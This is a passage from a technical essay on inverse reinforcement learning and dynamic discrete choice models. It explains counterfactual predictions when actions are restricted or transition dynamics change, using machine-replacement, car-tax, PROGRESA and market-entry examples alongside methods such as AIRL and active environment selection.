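Now suppose a lease forbids the owner from replacing a good machine. The ban also changes her future, so it may change how often she replaces a worn machine now. If we simply deleted the forbidden action and left the other choice probabilities alone, we would miss this effect and predict that she still replaces half of her worn machines.

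van der Laan and colleagues instead let the demonstrator choose again from the remaining actions. With $\log\pi$ standing in for the reward, the analyst solves

$$V^*(s)=\log\sum_{a\in A^*(s)}\exp\Big\{\log\pi(a\mid s)+\beta\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s')\Big\},$$

where $A^*(s)$ contains the actions still available in state $s$. The new choice probabilities are proportional to the exponentials inside the sum. Using $\log\pi$ is safe because shaping shifts the value of every remaining action in a state by the same amount, which doesn't affect the choice between them. The proof also allows the new choices to be more or less noisy than the old ones.

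The machine owner's predicted replacement rate for worn machines falls from 50 to 47 per cent. A new machine is worth a little less under the lease because she can no longer replace it early when a cheap spare is available.

The equation contains $p$ only inside an average of $V^*$ over next states. The analyst can estimate this average by regression on recorded transitions, updating it as $V^*$ changes. The records have to include the actions still allowed in the states people reach under the restriction. If a ban on early treatment made patients sicker than anyone in the data, the regression would be extrapolating.

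The study of sick employees described earlier applies this method, and its estimated fall in doctor's visits is almost the same at daily discount factors of 0.95 and 0.99 as at 0.90. The study also provides a check on using the log policy as a substitute for the reward. At a discount factor of 0.95, the restriction raises the estimated value of behaviour by 0.379 with $\log\pi$ as the reward. With an anchored reward, the value rises from $-1.308$ to $-0.919$, a gain of 0.389. In theory the two gains are equal, and separate estimation can easily account for the 0.01 difference.

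In the model estimated from the contraception data, couples who lose the option of sterilisation mostly switch to temporary contraception, which helps explain why the predicted number of births hardly changes.

Adding an action is much harder. If a workshop starts to offer a new kind of overhaul, the records have no data on owners choosing or declining it, or on machines that went through it. The analyst has to get both its reward and its consequences elsewhere, perhaps from a price list and an engineering test.

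### Why changed dynamics need a model

Suppose a new lubricant halves the chance that a good machine wears out, from 0.2 to 0.1. If the owner knew about it, she would replace 9 per cent of good machines instead of 10, and 55 per cent of worn ones instead of 50, because a new machine now lasts longer. But her rewards stay the same, so $\Delta$ is zero everywhere and relabelling leaves every record unchanged. The procedure would therefore predict no change in her behaviour.

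The analyst can't answer this question from the old records, because every next state in them came from a machine without the lubricant. More such records would only make the estimate of the old wear probability more precise. Kang and colleagues therefore say that when an intervention alters the transitions, the analyst has to estimate them, specify how the intervention changes them, and plan with the changed transitions.

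The analyst has to make the *change* in transition probabilities explicit. If 20 of 100 records of good machines that the owner kept show the machine wearing out, counting each of those 20 as half a record and each of the other 80 as 1.125 gives the right average future value for lubricated machines. The analyst could use these weights in a regression without writing down a table of transition probabilities. But each weight is the new probability of an outcome divided by the old one, so choosing the weights already requires a model of what the lubricant does. Reweighting the old records also can't reveal an outcome that is absent from them, such as the lubricant sometimes making machines catch fire.

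Sometimes the analyst knows the new dynamics completely, as a planner might with a proposed road network. The analyst then needs the old transition probabilities only to recover the reward, and a model-free method can do that without them. Van der Laan and colleagues include a version of this case, in which the demonstrator maximises $\log\pi$ in an environment with known transitions. But outside the original environment, $\log\pi$ may predict different behaviour than the true reward does.

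In their August 2026 survey, Rawat and Rust also conclude that when the dynamics change, "model-based methods remain necessary". Their stated reason is that inaccurate models fitted to limited data can compound errors in the estimated reward, and they cite Zeng and colleagues for this. This doesn't support their conclusion, because that risk is a reason to avoid models or, as Zeng and colleagues conclude, to build them more carefully.

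An analyst who asks about behaviour under transition probabilities that produced none of the data needs a transition model, because the soft Bellman equation can't be solved without one. This would be true even if models were perfect. The analyst has to accept compounding model errors to answer the question at all, and these errors may be large enough to make the answer useless.

Their conclusion also applies to prediction, not to recovering the reward. An analyst could recover the owner's reward with GLADIUS, then build an explicit model of lubricated machines and plan with it. The recovered reward would contain no errors from a model of the old machines, although it could still contain errors from the model-free estimate.

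### A car tax that changes resale prices

A tax on new cars changes the reward for buying one. The Danish study mentioned at the start shows why relabelling the reward wouldn't be enough to account for the tax.

Suppose a buyer pays 300,000 kroner for a new car and sells it three years later for 200,000, so that three years of ownership cost 100,000, ignoring fuel and repairs. A tax cut then lowers the price of a new car by 60,000, to 240,000. Few people will now pay 200,000 for a used one. If the resale price falls to 160,000, ownership costs 80,000, and the buyer saves 20,000 rather than the 60,000 they would save if the resale price stayed the same.

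Every resale price in the records was observed under the old tax. A lower tax changes what a car will be worth next year as well as today's reward. An analyst who adjusted only the purchase price would greatly overestimate how many people would buy new cars.

*Equilibrium Trade in Automobiles* (Gillingham, Iskhakov and colleagues, 2022) therefore models the whole market. Its consumers differ from one another and can trade cars, and the model solves for a stable pattern of ownership in which the market clears. The 2019 version, *Equilibrium Trade in Automobile Markets*, includes new and used cars of several types, the costs of buying and selling, taxes, and the ages at which people scrap their cars. Prices adjust until supply equals demand for every type and age of car.

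The researchers estimated the model from nearly 39 million observations of car ownership from one period to the next. They then solved for new prices and choices at each combination of tax rates. Cutting the tax on new cars would by itself raise total tax revenue. Combining the cut with a higher fuel tax, the reform described at the start, would also increase car ownership, while people would drive less and own newer cars.

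The model fits the existing data well, but that mainly tests it under the old tax. It also describes a market that has already settled, so the main results don't cover how existing owners would fare in the first few years of a new tax, when their cars suddenly lose value.

### A forecast that an experiment could check

Researchers can rarely test a counterfactual prediction, but they could with PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997 and paid poor rural families whose children attended school regularly. The average family received about \$55 a month in total, roughly a quarter of its income. Of the 506 villages in the evaluation, 320 were randomly assigned to the programme and 186 to a control group.

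In *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, Todd and Wolpin (2003) tried to predict the programme's effect without using data on families who had received the money. They used data from the control villages, and from the other villages before payments began, to estimate a model of parents' decisions about births, schooling and child labour.

Nobody in these data had received a subsidy, so Todd and Wolpin used children's wages to work out what money for schooling was worth to parents. A family that sends a child to school gives up what the child could have earned, and those earnings vary with things like the distance to the nearest city. How parents respond to a higher wage shows how they might respond to a payment for attendance. Todd and Wolpin then added the subsidy to each family's income and solved its decision problem again.

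For girls aged 12 to 15 in the programme villages, the model predicted an attendance rate of 74.9 per cent, and the actual rate was 74.4. For boys, it predicted 77.1 per cent, and the actual rate was 76.3. Some of this accuracy comes from errors that cancel, since the prediction was 1.8 percentage points too low for boys aged 12 and 13 and 4.4 points too high for those aged 14 and 15.

The size of the programme's effect is a harder test, because most children were attending school anyway. For girls in the programme villages, the model predicted an effect of 10.1 percentage points, and three ways of analysing the experiment gave estimates between 7.9 and 10.3. The model predicted about the same effect for boys, but the experiment found a smaller one that was usually not statistically significant. The model's predictions were least accurate for children who had finished sixth grade but were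 behind for their age. It overstated attendance by 7.2 points for these girls and 8.4 for these boys, although the experiment's estimates for such small groups are imprecise.

Even the result for girls may make the model look slightly better than it is. Todd and Wolpin calculated the effect by subtracting *actual* attendance without the subsidy from predicted attendance with it. The model tended to underpredict attendance without the subsidy by a few points, so comparing its own two predictions would probably have shown a larger effect. It also overstated the average wages of working children, by about 10 per cent for boys and 28 per cent for girls, which is a concern because wages identify the response to money.

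The forecast was still impressive, because none of the families in the estimation data had experienced the programme. The published version, by Wolpin and Todd (2006), also reports that the predicted effects track the experimental ones.

However, the experiment tests only one kind of counterfactual, because the subsidy changed the reward for attending school but not how children progress from one grade to the next. Todd and Wolpin used an explicit transition model, but their success doesn't show that they needed one. Rawat and Rust report that the serial-fiction study by Lee and colleagues, which recovered its reward with a model-free method, also predicted how a treatment group in a field experiment would behave.

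The transition model was more useful for estimating effects over whole lifetimes, which the experiment was too short to measure. Todd and Wolpin estimate that children would complete an extra 0.54 years of school if the programme had existed since their parents married. Making larger payments, but only for sixth grade and above, would add a further 0.14 years for girls and 0.11 for boys at the same total cost.

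These longer forecasts are also less reliable. When the researchers simulated families from the year of marriage, 8 to 38 years earlier, predicted attendance without the subsidy for children aged 12 to 15 was 6 to 10 percentage points below the actual rate. Predictions one year ahead were off by 0 to 5 points. Rawat and Rust describe this loss of accuracy, which arises here in a question about the reward because the analysts chose to simulate entire lives.

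Todd and Wolpin also hold children's wages fixed. They warn that if a large programme drew many children out of work, wages for the rest would probably rise, and more parents would be tempted to keep their children working. The subsidy would then change the wages families could expect next year, much as a car tax changes resale prices.

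## Whether a recovered reward holds when the dynamics change

An analyst who knows the new dynamics perfectly can still predict the wrong behaviour, because many rewards explain a demonstrator's old choices equally well but can lead to different choices under the new dynamics. The earlier prediction for the lubricated machine avoided this problem only because it used the owner's true reward.

### A machine that wears out faster

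Suppose the manufacturer switches to a cheaper part, and the probability that a good machine wears out in a period rises from 0.2 to 0.6. Both the owner and the analyst know this. The table shows the replacement rates the analyst would predict from each of four rewards, using the new wear probability.

| Reward | Distortion in the reward for keeping a good machine | Replaces good | Replaces worn |
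|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 13% | 38% |
| Recovered with an old wear probability of 0.4 instead of 0.2 | +0.29 | 11% | 44% |
| Recovered by assuming that replacing a worn machine earns −4 | −0.36 | 15% | 31% |
| Log of the choice probabilities | +0.58 | 10% | 50% |

The owner replaces fewer worn machines than before, because a new one now wears out quickly. She replaces slightly more good ones, because a good machine she keeps is now likely to wear out. An analyst who uses the log of the choice probabilities predicts no change.

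The distortions in the second column come from potential shaping. Write $p$ for the old transition probabilities and $q$ for the new ones. A reward shaped by $c(s)$ under the old dynamics is

$$r'(s,a)=\Big\{r(s,a)+c(s)-\beta\sum_{s'}q(s'\mid s,a)\,c(s')\Big\}+\beta\sum_{s'}\{q(s'\mid s,a)-p(s'\mid s,a)\}\,c(s').$$

The part in the first braces is the true reward plus shaping that suits the new dynamics, so it produces the right behaviour. The last term is left over. It acts as an extra reward or penalty for taking the action, one that the owner never receives.

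When the recovered reward is the log of the choice probabilities, $c$ is $-V$, and the leftover reward for keeping a good machine is $0.9\times0.4\times1.61=0.58$. Judged by her old values, the extra wear lowers her expected future value by exactly this amount, so the two cancel. The predicted behaviour therefore stays the same however often machines wear out, because this reward gives every state the same value.

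With the reward of $-4$ for replacing a worn machine, $c$ is 0 in the good state and $-1$ in the worn one, and the leftover term is a penalty of 0.36. The distortion of 0.29 comes instead from the original mistake about wear. It is half of 0.58 because 0.4 is halfway between 0.2 and 0.6.

### Which predictions survive a wrong anchor

Econometricians often describe the choice of an anchor reward as a normalisation, which suggests that it is harmless. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, work out when it really is. They write the rewards of each action as a function of the anchor's rewards. If $r_a$ lists the rewards of action $a$ in every state and $P_a$ is its table of transition probabilities, then

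$$r_a=A_a\,r_{\text{anchor}}+b_a,\qquad A_a=(I-\beta P_a)(I-\beta P_{\text{anchor}})^{-1}.$$

The analyst can calculate the vector $b_a$ from the choice probabilities and the transitions alone, but can set the anchor's rewards to any values. A prediction is safe if it is the same for every choice of those values.

In the machine example with the old wear probability, the equation for a good machine is

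$$r(\text{good, keep})=2.49+1.18\,r(\text{good, replace})-0.18\,r(\text{worn, replace}).$$

This is why assuming $-4$ instead of $-3$ for replacing a worn machine raised the recovered reward for keeping a good one by 0.18. Under the old dynamics, these two errors offset each other. With a wear probability of 0.6, the coefficients become 1.54 and $-0.54$, so the reward for keeping would have to be 0.54 too high to offset the same wrong assumption. It is only 0.18 too high, which leaves the 0.36 shortfall shown in the table.

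When only the transitions change, the prediction is safe if and only if $A_a$ stays the same for every action. Kalouptsidi and her co-authors credit this result to earlier work and call the condition restrictive. Almost any realistic change in how machines wear would violate it.

Changes in the reward are often safer. If a change adds a known amount, like the earlier rebate, the prediction is right with any anchor and any transitions. The same is true if every reward is multiplied by the same number, though the analyst then can't work out how much better or worse off the demonstrator would be. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that the only other change that is safe under all transitions is adding the same amount to every reward, which affects no choices. Even Rust's well-known calculation of how demand for bus engines would respond to their price depends on his normalisation if the price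 changes by a percentage of an estimated cost.

A simulated firm that decides each period whether to be in a market illustrates the difference. Entering costs 9, staying open costs 5.5 a period, and a firm that leaves receives a scrap value of 10. The data can't separate these three amounts, so researchers usually set one to zero. With a scrap value of zero, the estimated entry cost is $-0.5$, as if the firm were paid to enter. With a fixed cost of zero, the estimated entry cost is 113.5 and the scrap value is 120. Both versions fit the firm's behaviour perfectly. The table shows the predicted probability that a firm outside the market enters when demand is low.

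| Change | True model | Scrap value set to zero | Fixed cost set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Entry subsidy of 0.9 | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Entry cost 10 per cent lower | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |
| New pattern of demand | 87.0% | 87.0% | 87.0% |

In the true model, a subsidy of 0.9 and a 10 per cent cut in the entry cost are the same policy. But if the entry cost is negative, the 10 per cent cut amounts to a small tax, and if the entry cost is 113.5, it amounts to a subsidy of more than 11.

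The new pattern of demand in the last row is safe even though it changes the dynamics, because the firm can't influence demand, and demand affects only the profit from sales, which the analyst already knows from prices and quantities. The unknown costs depend on whether the firm is already in the market but not on demand, so the leftover shaping term is zero.

This exception is useful because many studies examine the effects of more volatile demand. But it relies on the assumption that scrap values don't change with demand, and they often do. Kalouptsidi and her co-authors cite her earlier study of shipping, which used the prices paid for demolished ships and found that scrap values varied dramatically with market conditions.

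### When land gets cheaper

The exception fails when the changing variable also affects the unknown costs. *Identification and Counterfactuals in Dynamic Models of Market Entry and Exit* (Aguirregabiria and Suzuki, 2013) simulates firms that must own land to operate, as hotels and large shops often do. A firm buys land when it enters the market and sells it when it leaves, and land prices change over time.

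In the true model, a rise of 1 in the land price raises the entry cost by 1, the scrap value by 0.96 and the running cost by 0.03. If the analyst sets the scrap value to zero, the estimated effect on the entry cost falls to 0.04 and the effect on the running cost rises to 0.17, which makes the money tied up in land look like an expense of staying open.

Aguirregabiria and Suzuki then lower the average land price from 10 to 9, so that at any given current price, firms expect lower prices in future. In the true model, firms outside the market become slightly less likely to enter at that price, because they can wait for cheaper land, and firms inside become more likely to sell before their land loses value. With the scrap value set to zero, the model predicts the opposite, because cheaper land appears to mean lower running costs. Its predicted probability of entry at a land price of 10 rises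 from 5.3 to 7.3 per cent.

Averaged over all land prices, entry becomes more common because firms face low prices more often. The true probability of entry rises from 7.1 to 10.4 per cent, while the normalised model predicts a rise to 15.1 per cent. A researcher who used the model and looked only at this average would get the direction right but predict more than twice the true increase.

Real data can produce similar reversals. Kalouptsidi and colleagues study American farmers who decide each year whether to plant crops. An earlier model assumed that leaving land unplanted had no fixed cost or benefit. The researchers instead used data on farmland sales, treating the sale price as a measure of the land's long-run value to its owner. They rejected the earlier assumption, estimating that leaving land unplanted just after it had grown crops cost an average of \$2,380 an acre.

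The old and new models predicted the same land-use response to a lasting change in crop returns. But they predicted changes in opposite directions under a tax on fertiliser, which would make replanting more expensive. The new estimates also have a weakness, since a sale price measures an owner's long-run value only under further assumptions about the land market.

### A range instead of a single answer

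*When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (2026) proves in general that if a prediction changes with the normalisation, the data can't determine it for some true parameter values. The paper calls it ill-posed to report such a prediction as identified. A prediction that is the same under every normalisation can still be uncertain for other reasons.

An analyst who can't justify a single anchor may still justify a range. Suppose the machine owner's analyst knows that replacing a good machine earns $-3$, but knows only that replacing a worn one earns between $-4$ and $-3$. When the wear probability rises to 0.6, the predicted replacement rate is between 13 and 15 per cent for good machines and between 31 and 38 per cent for worn ones. The analyst can therefore conclude that the owner will replace fewer worn machines than before. Without limits on the anchor, the replacement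 rate for good machines could be anything between 0 and 100 per cent.

Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, in *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*, develop this approach for dynamic choice models in general. They derive the narrowest bounds that the data and assumptions allow and show how to account for sampling error. If the outcome is a single number, such as the average gain in welfare, the possible values form an interval.

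The restrictions can come from economic theory. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki suggest assuming that entry costs, running costs and scrap values are all positive, which puts a lower limit on the entry cost whenever entering costs more than a firm can recover by leaving. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2026) shows that assumptions about the shape of the reward can sometimes determine it without fixing any action's reward in advance.

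Such assumptions can also narrow the range of possible discount factors. Hao and colleagues consider Iowa farmers who plant corn after corn about 40 per cent of the time. Assuming that the reward rises with market profitability, they find that the discount factor must lie between 0.68 and 0.85, whereas most studies fix it between 0.9 and 0.99. If those farmers are that impatient, a study that used a discount factor in the usual range would get both the reward and the predictions wrong.

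These bounds still take the distribution of the private shocks as given. Christensen and Connault (2019), in *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness*, vary that distribution instead and calculate the smallest and largest predictions among distributions close to the assumed one. An analyst unsure about both the anchor and the shock distribution would need to vary both, which would widen the range.

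### Separating the reward from shaping

Machine-learning researchers have tried to remove the shaping by restricting the reward. Justin Fu and colleagues designed AIRL, the adversarial method described earlier, for this purpose in 2018. Training pushes AIRL's score, $g+\beta h(s')-h(s)$, towards $\log\pi(a\mid s)$. They hoped that $g$ would be the true reward and $h$ would absorb everything else.

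If $g$ can depend on the action, this need not happen. Setting $g$ to $\log\pi$ and $h$ to zero fits perfectly, and the analyst is back to the reward that predicts no change. The guarantee therefore requires that the true reward and $g$ depend only on the state, and that each action has only one possible outcome. Under those conditions, matching the score to $\log\pi$ gives

$$g(s)+\beta h(s')-h(s)=r(s)+\beta V(s')-V(s),$$

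and rearranging gives

$$\{r(s)-g(s)\}-\{V(s)-h(s)\}=-\beta\,\{V(s')-h(s')\}.$$

The left side is the same whichever action the demonstrator takes, so the right side must be too. This means $V-h$ has the same value in every state the demonstrator could reach next from $s$. If enough states share a predecessor in this way, $V-h$ is constant across all states, and $g$ differs from the true reward only by a harmless constant.

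The argument fails when outcomes are random, because the score then depends partly on chance, and $g$ and $h$ of this form generally cannot match $\log\pi$ for every outcome.

Fu and colleagues tested whether a learned reward still works when the dynamics change, using a simulated four-legged ant. They learned a reward from an ant with working legs, then disabled two legs and trained a new policy on that reward. The damaged ant had to find a different way of moving. It learned to move forward when the reward depended only on the state, though less well than with the true reward, but failed when the reward could also depend on the action.

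Few problems in economics meet these conditions. In machine replacement, for example, the reward depends on the action because replacing a machine costs money, and wear is random. The owner's behaviour alone rules out a reward that depends only on the state. Under such a reward, replacing half of her worn machines would mean that she valued a good machine and a worn one equally. She would then replace half of her good machines too, but she replaces only 10 per cent of them.

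### Watching the same demonstrator in two environments

Observing the demonstrator under different dynamics can also remove the ambiguity, as in the earlier result of Cao and colleagues. Paul Rolland and colleagues studied the same problem in 2022. Both results assume that the analyst knows the choice probabilities exactly.

Suppose the analyst has watched the machine owner both before and after the wear probability rose from 0.2 to 0.6. An error in the reward can go unnoticed only if it is a shaping term in both environments. There must then be functions $c$ and $c'$ such that, for every state and action,

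$$c(s)-\beta\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,c(s')=c'(s)-\beta\sum_{s'}q(s'\mid s,a)\,c'(s').$$

Replacing a machine leads to a good one in both environments, so $c$ and $c'$ must be equal. For a good machine that the owner keeps, the equation then reduces to $0.36\{c(\text{good})-c(\text{worn})\}=0$, so $c$ must be the same in both states. The only error left is a constant added to every reward, so the analyst no longer needs an anchor. The owner's new replacement rates of 13 and 38 per cent would rule out every false reward in the earlier table.

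This is closely related to the condition of Kalouptsidi and colleagues. If $A_a$ is the same in the old and new environments for every action, all the rewards that fit the old behaviour predict the same new behaviour, and observing it would reveal nothing more about the reward. A new environment helps only if those rewards predict different behaviour there, so the analyst learns most from environments where people's behaviour was hard to predict.

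With limited data, the size of the change in dynamics matters. Suppose the analyst wants to know whether replacing a worn machine earns $-3$ or $-4$. If the wear probability rises to 0.6, the predicted replacement rates for worn machines are 38 and 31 per cent, and about 350 decisions would usually be enough to tell the two rewards apart. If it rises only to 0.25, the predicted rates are 48 and 47 per cent, and the analyst would need around 13,000 decisions. In theory, both changes determine the reward equally well.

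In 2024 Andreas Schlaginhaufen and Maryam Kamgarpour used principal angles to measure this difference. The shaping terms for each environment form a flat space in the space of all possible rewards, and principal angles measure how much two such spaces differ in direction. In the machine example, ignoring the harmless constant, each environment has one undetermined direction. The angle between those directions is 14 degrees for wear probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6, but only 2 degrees for 0.2 and 0.25. A small angle helps an analyst using data from one environment to predict behaviour in the other, but hinders one trying to learn the reward by combining data from both.

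### Choosing which environment to observe next

Sometimes the analyst can choose the new environment. A robotics lab can easily change the weight or friction of an object, and a driving simulator can change the road conditions, but each demonstration takes a skilled person's time. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how to choose the dynamics to minimise the number of demonstrations needed.

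The method assumes a softmax demonstrator and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. For each available environment $P$, it calculates a matrix $M_P$ that measures how strongly the demonstrator's best behaviour there responds to a small change in the weights. If such a change would not affect behaviour, as with shaping, no number of demonstrations in that environment can reveal it.

The method begins with a warm-up, in which the demonstrator performs the task in each environment in turn. After that, the analyst adds up the matrices of all the environments used so far to get $M_{\text{so far}}$, and picks the environment with the largest

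$$g(P)=\max_v\;\frac{v^\top M_P\,v}{v^\top M_{\text{so far}}\,v}.$$

Here $v$ ranges over the weight changes that at least one available environment can reveal. A high value means that behaviour in $P$ depends heavily on some part of the reward about which the earlier demonstrations provide little information. The matrices depend on the unknown reward, so the analyst computes them from the current reward estimate and updates that estimate after each round.

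Villin and colleagues judge the reward by training a new policy on it in each environment and measuring how far that policy falls short under the true reward. After $n$ rounds of $m$ demonstrations, the worst shortfall in any available environment is at most on the order of

$$\frac{d_*\,d_U}{n\,m},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. $d_U$ is the number of independent directions in the reward that the available environments can reveal, and $d_*$ adjusts this number for how noisy the demonstrations are. The guarantee requires a long enough warm-up that takes up no more than half the rounds, and it limits how many demonstrations each round can usefully contain.

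The number of environments affects the length of the warm-up but doesn't appear in this rate. If the analyst kept rotating through the environments, that number would replace $d_U$ in the corresponding bound. In an environment outside the available set, the shortfall can include a further amount that more demonstrations won't reduce, because behaviour there may depend on a part of the reward that the available environments don't reveal.

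Villin and colleagues tested the method on random environments with 20 states and five actions. In each run the analyst had ten environments and 100 demonstrations. The table gives the worst shortfall, multiplied by 100, over 1,000 environments the analyst had not used. In the "evenly different" sets, every pair of training environments differed by a similar amount, while the "unevenly different" sets mixed near-duplicates with unusual cases.

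| Method | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice without a warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Rotating through the environments | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Environment design, an earlier method by Thomas Kleine Buening and colleagues, also chooses the dynamics, but it has no comparable guarantee and must solve many more planning problems for each choice.

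When the environments in a set differed from one another by similar amounts, nearly all of the improvement came from using several of them, and choosing them cleverly added little. The choice mattered much more when the differences were uneven, because rotating through the environments wasted demonstrations on near-duplicates.

In the last two rows, policies trained on a reward learned in one environment did worse than a direct copy of the demonstrator's behaviour when the dynamics changed. A policy trained on a reward with the wrong shaping can adapt in the wrong direction, whereas a copied policy fails to adapt. In these tests, recovered rewards carried over to new circumstances better than copied behaviour only once the analyst had data from more than one environment, even though better transfer is the usual argument for recovering a reward.

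The active method also worked well in a set of 100 mazes. Without a warm-up, it needed 20 demonstrations to match what rotation achieved with 100. It often chose mazes in which the demonstrator couldn't reach any of the goals. These mazes are informative because a softmax demonstrator then moves at random, which shows that the reachable squares are all worth the same.

The version without a warm-up did best in the harder tests, although the proof requires one. The analyst also can't work out from the theory how long the warm-up should be, because the answer depends on the unknown reward, so Villin and colleagues set it to a third of the demonstrations. They tested only environments small enough to solve exactly and leave larger problems to future work.

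The simulated demonstrators also understood each new environment immediately. A real driver in a simulator with icy roads would need time to learn how the car handles, and the early demonstrations would partly reflect false beliefs about the ice. Villin and colleagues show that an imperfect demonstrator adds error in proportion to how far their behaviour falls short of optimal. This is a particular concern for a method that seeks out unusual environments, where people are most likely to misjudge the effects of their actions. An analyst working with people should let them practise in each new environment before recording anything.
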